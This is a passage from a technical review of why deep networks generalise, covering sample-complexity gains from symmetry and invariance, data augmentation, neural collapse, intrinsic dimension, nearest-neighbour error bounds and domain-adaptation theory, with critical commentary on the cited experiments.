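Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, derived a similar saving for classifiers that never magnify a small change in the input. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 · C · N / m) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m)

for C classes and m training examples. N is the number of balls it takes to cover all possible inputs, where the radius of each ball depends on how clearly the network separates the classes on its training images. An invariant classifier has to cover only one version of each image. If T transformations move images well away from their originals and do not squeeze them together, N falls by a factor of T and the first term by √T. Four rotations therefore halve that term. The 256 shifts of a 16 × 16 image, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other, divide it by 16.

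A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, so Sokolić and colleagues also measured the gap. They rotated each MNIST digit by a random multiple of 180°, 90° or 45°, which gives groups of size T = 2, 4 and 8. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that averages over rotated copies of its input. The ratio of the two networks' gaps was roughly √T. The ordinary network did worse than this predicts with few training images and better with many, and they suspect it had partly learned the invariance.

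Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, found how fast the error falls for kernel ridge regression, a classical method that predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is proportional to

(σ² · V / n)^(s/(s + d/2))

where s is the smoothness of the target function (roughly, how many derivatives it has) and d is the number of dimensions. V is the volume of the input space after merging all transformed versions of an input into one point. On the hardest targets, no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

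Invariance to a finite group G divides V by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. The theorem requires s > d/2, so the exponent lies between ½ and 1. Invariance to a group of four rotations therefore cuts the error by a factor between 2 and 4.

Invariance under a group reduces the number of examples needed by ruling out functions. Any smooth function on a circle is a weighted sum of the waves sin kθ and cos kθ. If reflecting the circle from left to right must leave the function unchanged, only sines with odd k and cosines with even k can appear. About half of the waves remain, so there are about half as many coefficients to estimate.

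A continuous group has a stronger effect because it lowers d. Suppose we want to learn the temperature on a globe where it depends only on latitude. Any rotation about the axis leaves the temperature unchanged, so the problem shrinks from two dimensions to one. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data instead of 32 times.

In theory, invariance to shifts reduces the data needed for 32 × 32 images by a factor of 1,024, and ignoring the order of ten items in a set reduces it by a factor of 3.6 million. For a cloud of m points in space, ignoring rotations and translations reduces the dimension from 3m to 3m − 6. But these gains apply to large training sets. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows, for a similar kernel method, that the gain is smaller at first and approaches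 the group size only as the number of examples grows.

Results about kernels need not hold for trained networks, but *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) reports that kernel theories adequately described how ordinary finite-width networks generalised on datasets with symmetries.

### When the symmetry fails

These gains require the symmetry to hold exactly for the task. Otherwise, an invariant predictor makes errors that more data cannot remove. Suppose a 6 turned upside down looked exactly like a 9. A network invariant to half turns could not tell them apart, and with ten equally common digits it would misclassify at least 10% of the images. An ordinary network would become more accurate than the invariant one once it had enough examples.

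The inputs must also have the symmetry. Photographs of dogs are nearly always upright, so a learner that ignores rotation gains almost nothing by pooling each one with three rotated versions that almost never occur.

Invariance also does not help if the transformation leaves the input unchanged. A quarter turn does not change a cross or a circle, so Sokolić and colleagues' bound does not improve for those shapes. They checked this by averaging each MNIST digit with its rotated copies, and the invariant network did no better than the ordinary one on these images.

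Finally, the calculated savings are for an invariant method relative to one with none of the symmetry. A convolutional network already handles shifts fairly well, so making it fully invariant to them would save far less than a factor of 1,024.

### Augmentation as extra data

Data augmentation is the usual way to teach an invariance. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured its value in extra images:

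extra images = f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

Here f_aug(x) is the accuracy of a network trained with augmentation on x images, and f_ref⁻¹ gives the number of images that a network trained without augmentation needs to reach the same accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 networks on up to about 200,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger dataset in the same format as CIFAR-10, and fitted a smooth curve to each set of accuracies.

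TrivialAug, a policy that picks at random from 14 changes of colour and geometry and adds mirroring and cropping, helped a network trained on 50,000 images about as much as 100,000 extra images would have. Its benefit fell quickly as the dataset grew. Replacing every image with a single altered version lowered accuracy, which suggests that the altered images are not quite like real ones. Mirroring alone helped less on small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 images.

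In theory, mirroring, a group of two elements, should always double the data. At 350,000 images it should therefore be worth another 350,000, but the fitted curves, extrapolated beyond the images used in the experiment, put its value at about zero. A decline makes sense if a network trained on that many photographs has already learned most of the mirror symmetry.

Augmentation seems to do more than teach invariance, because building the invariance into the network doesn't always work as well. Geiping and colleagues tested three ways of making a network exactly invariant to mirroring, including averaging its predictions for an image and its mirror image. All three beat a plain network, but networks trained with random mirroring did better on small and medium datasets. The invariant networks caught up only as the data grew.

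Augmentation also helped when it matched no symmetry in the data. In one experiment, each of ten classes consisted of rotated copies of a single photograph. Training on mirrored or cropped versions, which rotation can never produce, still improved accuracy on new rotations, and cropping improved it greatly. Geiping and colleagues found that random augmentation kept the training updates noisier late in training and led to flatter minima. Part of its benefit therefore probably comes from regularisation, so the number of extra images that augmentation replaces doesn't measure the benefit of invariance alone.

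Augmentation can help more than extra data when the test distribution shifts. On CIFAR-10 test images with added corruptions such as blur and noise, strong augmentation helped more than any number of extra images from the training distribution.

Sokolić and colleagues tested learned invariance more directly. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks on original images together with shifted and mirrored copies, and penalised some of the networks for representing an image and its copy differently. The penalty raised test accuracy from 76.74% to 79.08% with 5,000 training images, and from 93.65% to 94.50% with all 50,000. These gains are useful but modest, perhaps because the networks had already learned much of the invariance from the copies.

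### Which invariances networks can learn

A network's architecture affects what it can learn to ignore. According to *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the input, such as border pixels that never affect the label. In a model task where only a few directions matter, the ratio of the weights along those directions to the other weights grows as the square root of the number of training examples.

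Fully connected networks handle rotations and smooth deformations poorly, which fits the rise in R_f during their training. The thesis attributes this to sparsity. Training concentrates the hidden units on a limited number of input directions, so the learned function varies too much when an image deforms slightly. On image datasets, fully connected networks did better when their weights barely moved and they behaved like a kernel method. Learning features can therefore hurt generalisation if the architecture does not suit the invariance.

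Deep convolutional networks can also learn that different combinations of parts mean the same thing. In the thesis's model of this, each class consists of a few high-level features, each of those consists of lower-level ones, and so on. Any feature can appear as one of m interchangeable combinations, called synonyms. With c classes and L levels, a deep convolutional network needs on the order of

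c · m^L

examples. With ten classes, ten synonyms, three levels and two parts per feature, that is about 10,000 examples, although 100 million different inputs are possible. At about this number of examples, the network's representation stops changing when one synonym replaces another. Shallow networks need exponentially many examples as the input grows. The result depends on low-level features having some correlation with the class, as they almost always do when the combinations are drawn at random.

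### From some categories to others

A network would need far fewer examples if it learned invariance to lighting or blur once for all categories instead of separately for each. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks do this, using ImageNet and FaceScrub, a face dataset. During training, only some categories appeared in both normal and transformed versions, such as sharp and blurred. They then tested the networks on transformed images of the other categories.

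When only a few categories had appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images of those categories almost perfectly but failed on transformed images of the others, mostly assigning them to one of the few seen transformed. The transformation had become a spurious feature, so high accuracy on transformed images did not require an invariant representation.

Accuracy on the other categories rose as more categories appeared in both versions. To see whether invariance rose with it, Jang and colleagues scored each active unit by

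1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are its activations for the normal and the transformed image. The score is 1 if the transformation makes no difference and 0 if it switches the unit on or off. Scores rose with the number of transformed categories, and except when that number was small, they were nearly the same for categories that had never appeared transformed. The networks had therefore learned an invariance that was not tied to particular categories.

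Blurring and filtering raised invariance about twice as much as rotation and thinning. For rotation, accuracy on the other categories improved by only a few percent.

Transfer is also weak when all classes vary in the same way but some have few examples. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, with between 5 and 4,828 training images per class. They gave each image one random rotation, background brightness or stroke thickness, and measured how much a new transformation changed the network's class probabilities. The probabilities changed more for smaller classes.

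Training on images from small classes more often helped only partly, because repeating an image does not show it at a new angle. The gap between small and large classes remained even when every class had the same number of original characters and the large classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. So the small classes mainly lacked varied examples of the transformation.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a generative model on all the classes together to imitate the variation between images, and used it to create new versions of images for the classifier. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes of all sizes. All the networks in it were shown the small classes more often later in training.

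| Training set | No generated images | With generated images | With the true transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, varied background | 42.2% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| Characters, varied stroke thickness | 39.5% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| German traffic signs | 64.5% | 75.2% | not known |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 42.7% | not known |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 17.0% | 17.4% | not known |

The gains are large for characters and traffic signs and small elsewhere, with none on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. Oddly, training on generated images worked better than training with the true transformation for backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model that generated the images had also learned natural variation in the handwriting. If so, not all of the improvement comes from invariance to the background.

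### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

During training, a network may see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. To recognise a Thunderbird from the side, it has to combine what it learned from both. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks to name both the object and the viewpoint. One of their datasets has 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, giving 25 combinations. They held out some combinations for testing and varied how many of the rest appeared in training, keeping the total number of training images fixed.

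When the training set covered more combinations but had the same number of images, accuracy rose substantially on held-out combinations and fell somewhat on new images of combinations seen in training. How much a training image helps therefore depends on what the other images already cover, which a formula that counts only examples does not capture.

Separate networks for category and viewpoint did much better on held-out combinations than one network that shared its layers between the tasks, in line with Camposampiero and colleagues' results. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. Doubling the shared network's width barely changed the result, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more units.

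Madan and colleagues explain the difference by specialisation, in which some units respond to one category from any viewpoint and others to one viewpoint for any category. They score a category unit by

√(S · I), with S = (p − q)/(p + q) and I = 1 − (highest − lowest)

where p is the unit's average activation for its preferred category and q its average for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest and lowest values are its activations for the preferred category across viewpoints. A unit with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 whose activation varies between 0.7 and 0.9 has S = 0.6, I = 0.8 and a score of 0.69. Scores rose along with accuracy on the held-out combinations and were higher in the separate networks. This supports the explanation, but the experiment did not change specialisation by itself.

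### Networks without built-in symmetry

An ordinary network can cut the number of examples it needs by at most a factor equal to the size of the symmetry group, and how close it comes depends on how much of the symmetry it learns. Augmentation helps it learn more. *SEIS* (2026) trained image networks with and without random geometric changes such as rotation. In a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, augmentation raised the invariance score at the narrowest layer from about 0.09 to 0.18. In a classifier, it raised an equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62.

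*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a built-in symmetry can reduce the training data a network needs because it narrows the search for good weights. It cites experiments on classifying textures with little training data, where a rotation-invariant architecture beat convolutional networks trained on rotated copies. For mirroring, Geiping and colleagues found that augmentation beat built-in invariance on small datasets. The size of the symmetry group may explain the difference. Mirroring can at most double the data, so the regularising effect of augmentation can easily outweigh the benefit of building in the symmetry, whereas rotation offers a much larger gain when textures occur at every angle.

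*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that the advantage of a symmetric architecture over augmentation depends on the two using unequal amounts of computation at test time. This fits the averaging argument, since running an ordinary network on every transformed copy of the input and averaging the results makes it invariant to a known group. For quarter turns, this takes four runs per image and no extra training data. The method can't be used for changes of background, because nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. The network has to learn that invariance from varied examples, and the experiments on small classes suggest that each class needs some variety of its own.

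## Class structure in the last layer and test accuracy

If a representation ignores nuisance factors, images of one class should lie close together in it, whatever their lighting or angle. This may explain generalisation within the training distribution. The representation of a new cat photograph would fall among those of the training cats, so the readout would classify it correctly. The explanation is hard to test because a network can group its training images by class without doing the same for new ones.

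### Neural collapse

Researchers usually go on training a classifier after it has fitted every training image, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the representations of the training images then settle into a very regular pattern, which they called neural collapse. It has four parts:

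1. The representations of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), the widest spacing possible.
3. The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the image's representation.

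With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between any two, measured from the centre, is 120°. With ten classes, the angle is about 96°. Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two parts imply the other two for two standard ways of choosing the readout.

In an experiment with three convolutional designs and seven image datasets, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations between the epoch when training error first reached about zero and the last epoch. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points, the largest was 3.0, and the largest loss was 2.7.

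This is weak evidence that collapse improves generalisation. A ResNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.7% at the start of this last phase to 89.4% at the end. The learning rate also fell during training, which may account for some of the gains. Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the lowest test error at the last epoch, which favours that epoch in the comparison.

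### Collapse on new images

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) distinguish collapse on the training set from collapse on new images. They conjecture that collapse on the training set occurs for any training set with at least two labels, which would include one with shuffled labels. If so, the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true and random labels should both collapse on their training sets, although the generalisation gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random labels.

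Collapse on new images would guarantee good predictions if each image landed on the point for its correct class. This definition is too strong because it applies to training sets of every size. Even a network trained on ten images would have to classify as well as any classifier could. A weaker definition requires only that each new image land on one of the class points, which a network could do while guessing at random.

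Hui and colleagues measured the variance of representations within classes, divided by the variance between class means. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero for training images but not for test images. The test ratio did not approach zero for any combination of network and dataset that they tried. On a few datasets, even the training ratio stayed well above zero.

As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images became more tightly clustered within each class and the training images less so. Hui and colleagues warn against treating the tighter clustering of test images as a mechanism for generalisation, because a network that scatters new images of one class will usually misclassify many of them. Lower variance on test images is therefore nearly the same finding as lower test error.

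The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes ResNet-18 networks, trained with three different optimisers, that all collapsed on their training data but differed in test accuracy. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that inspections of deep networks' last layers do not support the claim that collapse is complete. Collapse is not necessary for generalisation, since networks trained for less than one pass through their data can generalise as well as networks that fit their training set perfectly. It can also erase distinctions that a later task needs.

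### Intrinsic dimension

Neural collapse describes how small the clusters are, while intrinsic dimension describes their shape. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that can locate a point in the representation without losing much information. For example, the positions of a bead on a curved wire have intrinsic dimension 1, even though the wire bends through three-dimensional space.

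Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances between each image's representation and its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In many dimensions there is much more room slightly further out, so the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. For N images, the estimate with the highest likelihood is

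d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

If the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, the average logarithm is 0.05 and d is 20. If it is about 65% further away, d is 2.

In 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the representations rose in the early layers and then fell, reaching between 12 and 25 in the last hidden layer, which has 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer had lower test error, with a correlation of 0.94. An image counted as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. The estimate used only about 2,000 training images and no held-out labels, so it is a real prediction of test error.

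When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on shuffled MNIST labels, the dimension grew in the later layers instead of falling. This need not conflict with neural collapse. Shrinking a cluster uniformly leaves r₂/r₁ unchanged, so a network can pack each class tightly while the points within it still spread in many directions.

Theory gives a reason to expect low dimension to help. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) derives an upper limit on test loss that shrinks with the number of training examples N as N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the last hidden layer's representation. Halving the limit takes about 1,000 times as many examples when d is 10 and about a million times as many when d is 20. The dimension of the dataset is roughly an upper limit on that of the representation. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of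 Images and Its Impact on Learning*, found that networks learn low-dimensional datasets more easily and generalise better on them, so a low d may partly reflect an easy dataset. The 14 networks all share one dataset, however, so something else must explain the differences among them. Depth is a candidate, since the deeper ResNets had lower dimension and lower error.

It is also doubtful that the estimates measure dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if the layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they cannot stretch distances by more than some fixed factor. Almost all network layers are Lipschitz. Yet the estimates rise steeply in early layers of both vision and language models, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

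Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels. This cannot lower the data's true dimension, since brightness is an extra way for images to vary. Their estimate of the dimension still fell from about 13 to about 3, because the added brightness stretched the data so far along one direction that the other directions hardly affected the distances between neighbours.

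Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates of a representation's dimension closely follow how evenly its variance is spread over its directions. The estimates still correlate with test error, but the correlation probably reflects that spread more than the number of coordinates.

### Effective dimension in 52 networks

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the spread directly, as the effective dimension

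(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Ten equal variances give 10, and one dominant variance gives a value near 1. Yadav defines a network's total compression as the logarithm of the last layer's effective dimension divided by the first layer's, so a fall from 100 to 10 gives −2.3. This is a different quantity from compression measured in bits.

Across 52 networks pretrained on ImageNet, the correlation between total compression and ImageNet accuracy was −0.65, so networks that reduced the dimension more tended to be more accurate. Compression accounted for about 42% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation strengthened to −0.71 after Yadav controlled for the number of parameters.

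However, the effective dimension of the last layer alone correlated positively with accuracy (0.50). If more accurate networks compress more and still end with a higher dimension, they must start with a much higher one. The correlation of −0.65 may therefore reflect differences in the first layer more than changes in the last.

The sign also changed in language models. Among eight text classifiers, those with a higher final dimension had lower accuracy (correlation −0.96). For 15 text-generating models, Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality", but measures quality by the final effective dimension, which is also part of the definition of compression. Yadav suggests using the size of the change and ignoring its direction, but this rule was chosen after seeing the signs and needs testing on new models.

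Yadav claims that the relationship is causal, based on two interventions in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first added noise to the activations of the last hidden layer.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Rise in effective dimension | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 219 | −1.5 points |
| ResNet-34 | 85.9% | 217 | −1.7 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.4% | 666 | −75.7 points |

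Across all noise levels, the change in effective dimension correlated at −0.94 with the change in accuracy, but this mostly reflects the DenseNet. In the two ResNets, effective dimension rose from below 10 to more than 200 while accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence that the dimension matters little by itself. Independent noise adds variance in every direction, which automatically raises the effective dimension, and it also blurs the boundaries between classes. The noise could therefore cause both changes without either causing the other. Among the 52 networks, the relationship ran the opposite way, with a higher final dimension going with higher accuracy.

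The second intervention kept only the 14 to 16 directions with the most variance. Accuracy changed by −0.06 to +0.02 points. If a lower dimension caused better generalisation, accuracy should have risen. The result does show that the readout uses only a few directions.

### A bound from nearest neighbours

Göring and colleagues replaced measures of shape with a direct question, which is whether an image's nearest neighbours in the representation share its label. Their bound on a network's test error follows from these steps, given here for CIFAR-10:

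1. Split the 50,000 training images into five folds of 10,000. Set one fold aside and train a second network from scratch on the other 40,000 images.
2. Classify each image in the held-out fold by a majority vote among its nearest neighbours in the second network's representation, and count the errors.
3. On the same images, count how often the vote differs from the second network's own prediction.
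4. On separate images, whose labels are not needed, count how often the second network's prediction differs from that of the full network, which trained on all 50,000.

The full network can be wrong only if the second network is wrong or the two disagree. The second network can be wrong only if the vote is wrong or those two disagree. Therefore

error of the full network ≤ error of the vote + disagreement between vote and network + instability of training

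Each measured rate needs an allowance for chance, so with 10,000 images, a measured rate of 5% gives an upper limit of about 6.4%. The final guarantee holds with 95% confidence, even after choosing the best fold and the best number of neighbours.

In the table below, each cell gives the test error and then the guaranteed maximum.

| Network, trained from scratch | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
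| Fully connected | 1.5%, 4.9% | 44.6%, 95.5% | 75.2%, 100% |
| Small vision transformer | 0.9%, 3.5% | 12.3%, 31.9% | 37.1%, 99.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.6%, 2.6% | 4.7%, 13.0% | 21.2%, 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7%, 2.9% | 4.3%, 12.4% | 19.4%, 44.6% |

The guarantee of 12.4% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 is far tighter than the 58.2% from the 2022 compression bound. Göring and colleagues attribute 5.7 percentage points of it to the vote, 1.8 to disagreement and 1.2 to instability. Allowances for chance account for most of the remaining 3.7 points. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, all three terms are large, so the guarantee is almost useless.

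The bound is tight mainly because it uses held-out labels. Step 2 is a test on 10,000 images that the second network has never seen. One could skip the vote and count that network's own errors on these images. By the argument above, its error rate on them is at most 5.7 + 1.8 = 7.5%, and a bound built on it would need fewer allowances for chance. The nearest-neighbour vote therefore loosens the guarantee, but it separates the error due to the representation from the error due to the readout. Like Yang and colleagues' regret, the method measures how well a network generalises but does not derive this from something known beforehand.

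If the representation comes from other data, the last two terms disappear and only the vote remains. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues guarantee an error of at most 20.1% with ImageNet weights and 65.8% with random weights. Both guarantees are two to three percentage points above the measured error. More parameters did not bring a better guarantee. On ImageNet, the guarantee was 23.1% for a version of DINOv2 with 304 million parameters and 23.5% for one with 1.1 billion.

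They also report guarantees on ImageNet-V2, where the margin above the measured error is wider (about 5.5 points, versus 2.2 on ImageNet), and they attribute this to the harder data. The number of images explains the wider margin better, because holding out a fifth of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images leaves 2,000 for evaluation, and the formula gives about 5.5 points for that number. The vote also uses labelled ImageNet-V2 images as neighbours, so the guarantee does not cover a network applied to a new distribution without labels.

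### Double descent in the readout

Classical theory predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model grows. In deep networks it often falls a second time, a pattern called double descent. Test error peaks near the size at which the network can just fit its training set.

Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks up to 32 times the standard width on CIFAR-10, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels replaced at random. The nearest-neighbour vote's error fell steadily as width increased, and noisy labels raised it without changing the shape of the curve. Only the disagreement between the vote and the network peaked, near the size at which the network just fits the data. At that size the representation already separated the classes well, but the readout failed to use that separation. Ketha and Ramaswamy found the same failure in networks trained on corrupted labels.

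Voting may overstate the quality of the representation somewhat. When a few training images have wrong labels, their neighbours outvote them, whereas a readout trained to zero error must fit them all. Fitting a strongly regularised readout to the same representation would show how much of the peak comes from the readout's training and how much from the smoothing effect of voting.

A related experiment added Gaussian noise to all the weights of a ResNet-18. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the vote still classified 84% of images correctly, while the network's own accuracy fell to 67%. The vote's advantage ranged from 2 to 46 percentage points across activation functions and levels of label corruption. Göring and colleagues suggest that bounds based on noisy weights are often loose because they have to account for a fragile readout.

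The comparison is not quite even, because the vote can use 40,000 labelled images as references. If these pass through the same noisy network, they shift along with the image being classified, while the readout stays fixed apart from its own noise. The images also came from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the 84% is not a test accuracy.

### Scattering the classes

The best evidence that class structure causes generalisation is the penalty that pushes images of one class apart, which ruined test accuracy on house numbers but not training accuracy. The error of the nearest-neighbour vote rose as test accuracy fell. The penalty is the average of

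(cosine similarity of the representations of i and j)²

over pairs of images i and j with the same label. It reaches zero when every such pair is at right angles. Göring and colleagues gave it 2,500 times the weight of the classification loss, phased it in over 500 of the 5,000 epochs, and applied it to every hidden layer of a six-layer fully connected network. They used one random seed for each of the four activation functions.

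This shows that fitting the labels is not enough to produce a good representation. It does not isolate the effect of class structure, because the penalty also constrains the network in other ways. Two nearly identical pictures of a "7" must receive very different vectors, even in the first layer, so the network has to respond sharply to tiny changes in the pixels. Novak and colleagues found that networks with this kind of sensitivity generalise worse. The penalty also stops early layers from sharing simple features, such as edges, between images of one digit. A cleaner test would apply the penalty only to the last hidden layer and also measure sensitivity to noise.

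### Why training produces class structure

A high score on the nearest-neighbour vote means that new images land near training images with the same label. This is a useful description of a network that generalises, but it does not explain why training on true labels arranges new images this way, a question Göring and colleagues leave to future work.

Proofs about neural collapse do not yet explain why a network classifies new images correctly. Several of the proofs that Hui and colleagues list use simplified models in which the representation of each training image is a free vector that the optimiser can place anywhere. In such a model, the vectors of one class converge because this lowers the loss. The model has no pixels, so it gives the same result for true and shuffled labels and does not determine the representation of a new image. An explanation would have to include how the layers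 turn similar images into similar vectors, which depends on the architecture and the regularities of real photographs.

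## Training for representations that are the same across environments

A network trained on photographs learns some regularities that fail elsewhere, such as the link between cows and grass. If invariance explains why representations generalise, training a network to ignore whatever differs between countries, cameras or hospitals should make it more accurate in new ones. Such training changes the representation directly, so it tests the explanation better than correlations between invariance and accuracy do. Researchers have tried it with several definitions of invariance and have found it very hard to improve on ordinary training.

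Much of this literature calls an environment a domain. The labelled training data come from the source domain, and the model has to work in the target domain.

### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then has to work for a new user, whose email nobody has labelled. For any classifier h from a family H, they prove that

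target error ≤ source error + ½ d(source, target) + λ

leaving out an allowance for the finite number of examples.

The source error is the share of the first group's email that h gets wrong, which labelled data can estimate.

The distance d measures how much the two domains differ, based on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. Two classifiers may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs in H. If some pair disagrees on 5% of the source emails and 20% of the target emails, ½d is at least 15 percentage points. Disagreement doesn't depend on the true labels, so d can be estimated from unlabelled email, provided that H is not too rich.

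The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any classifier in H achieves. The classifier that achieves it is the best joint classifier, h\*. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, and source data are a poor guide to the target.

The proof is short:

1. On a target email, h can be wrong only if h\* is wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus their disagreement rate on the target.
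2. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than their disagreement rate on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h\*.
4. Add these up. The two errors of h\* make λ.

For example, if h has a source error of 4%, ½d is 15 points, and h\* has an error of 2% on the source and 3% on the target, then the target error of h is at most 24%. But measuring λ requires target labels, which are missing.

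### Making the domains indistinguishable

The bound suggests a recipe: find a representation in which the two domains look alike, keep the source error low, and hope that λ stays small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this into a training method. They attach a second classifier to the representation, which tries to tell whether each example comes from the source or the target. Each training step works as follows:

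1. Compute the representations of a batch that is half source examples and half unlabelled target examples.
2. Adjust the readout and the earlier layers to predict the labels of the source half better.
3. Adjust the domain classifier to tell the two halves apart better.
4. Reverse the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before passing it to the earlier layers, so that they change in the direction that makes its task harder.

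The representation therefore minimises

label loss on the source − α × loss of the domain classifier

while the domain classifier minimises its own loss. The weight α sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy on the source.

Ganin and colleagues tested a small version of the adversarial network on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. The network learned to classify reviews of one type of product as positive or negative, using 2,000 labelled examples, and was also trained on 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another type. Over the 12 pairs of product types, its average accuracy on the second type was 76.3%, a tiny gain over the 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier. A significance test put the probability that the adversarial network was better at 87%.

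Using features from a stack of denoising autoencoders, like those of Vincent and colleagues, helped much more. With these features, the ordinary network averaged 80.3%, and adding the domain classifier raised this to 81.3%. Yet the denoising features, which brought the larger of the two gains, were less invariant to the domain, because they made it easier to tell the products apart than the raw word counts did. The theory allows this, though Ganin and colleagues concede that it seems to be a contradiction. The bound is only an upper limit, and better features can also lower λ or the source error.

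### Aligned features with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the recipe meets its training objective perfectly but the classifier fails completely on the target inputs. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every source and target input correctly, so λ is zero.

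Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number. Both domains are then spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guess. But the source positives lie above ½ and the target positives below it. Any classifier that predicts labels from this representation is wrong in one domain wherever it is right in the other. Its two error rates therefore always add up to 100%, and if it is perfect on the source, it gets every target example wrong.

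The bound still holds because the representation has raised λ from 0 to 1. Adversarial training reduces the other two terms but cannot detect this increase. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that replaces λ with the difference between the two domains' labelling rules. In this example, one rule fits both domains before the representation is applied, so the alignment created the conflict between their rules.

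Half of the examples are positive in both domains here. Different label proportions cause the separate problem that Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated with two environments in which 50% and 90% of the labels are positive. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for two classes,

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

whenever D_labels is at least as large as D_features. Each D is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains, in bits, for the labels and for the representations respectively. With proportions of 50% and 90% and representations that match exactly, the two errors must add up to at least 7%. This is a loose limit, because the classifier has to predict "positive" equally often in both domains, which already makes the errors add up to at least 40%.

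*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label proportions differ across environments, better alignment of the representations raises the lowest possible joint error. A classifier whose error is far above that limit may still improve with better alignment.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer digit recognition between MNIST, postal digits and house numbers, which contain the ten digits in different proportions. On four such tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theory about proportions, but it would also occur if the network gradually matched the wrong digits to each other, as in the interval example. The experiment does not separate the two causes.

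### Keeping the best readout the same

Invariant risk minimisation drops the demand that representations have the same distribution everywhere and enforces the same-readout definition of invariance instead. Arjovsky and colleagues minimise the total loss

Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being an optimal readout for Φ in every environment e

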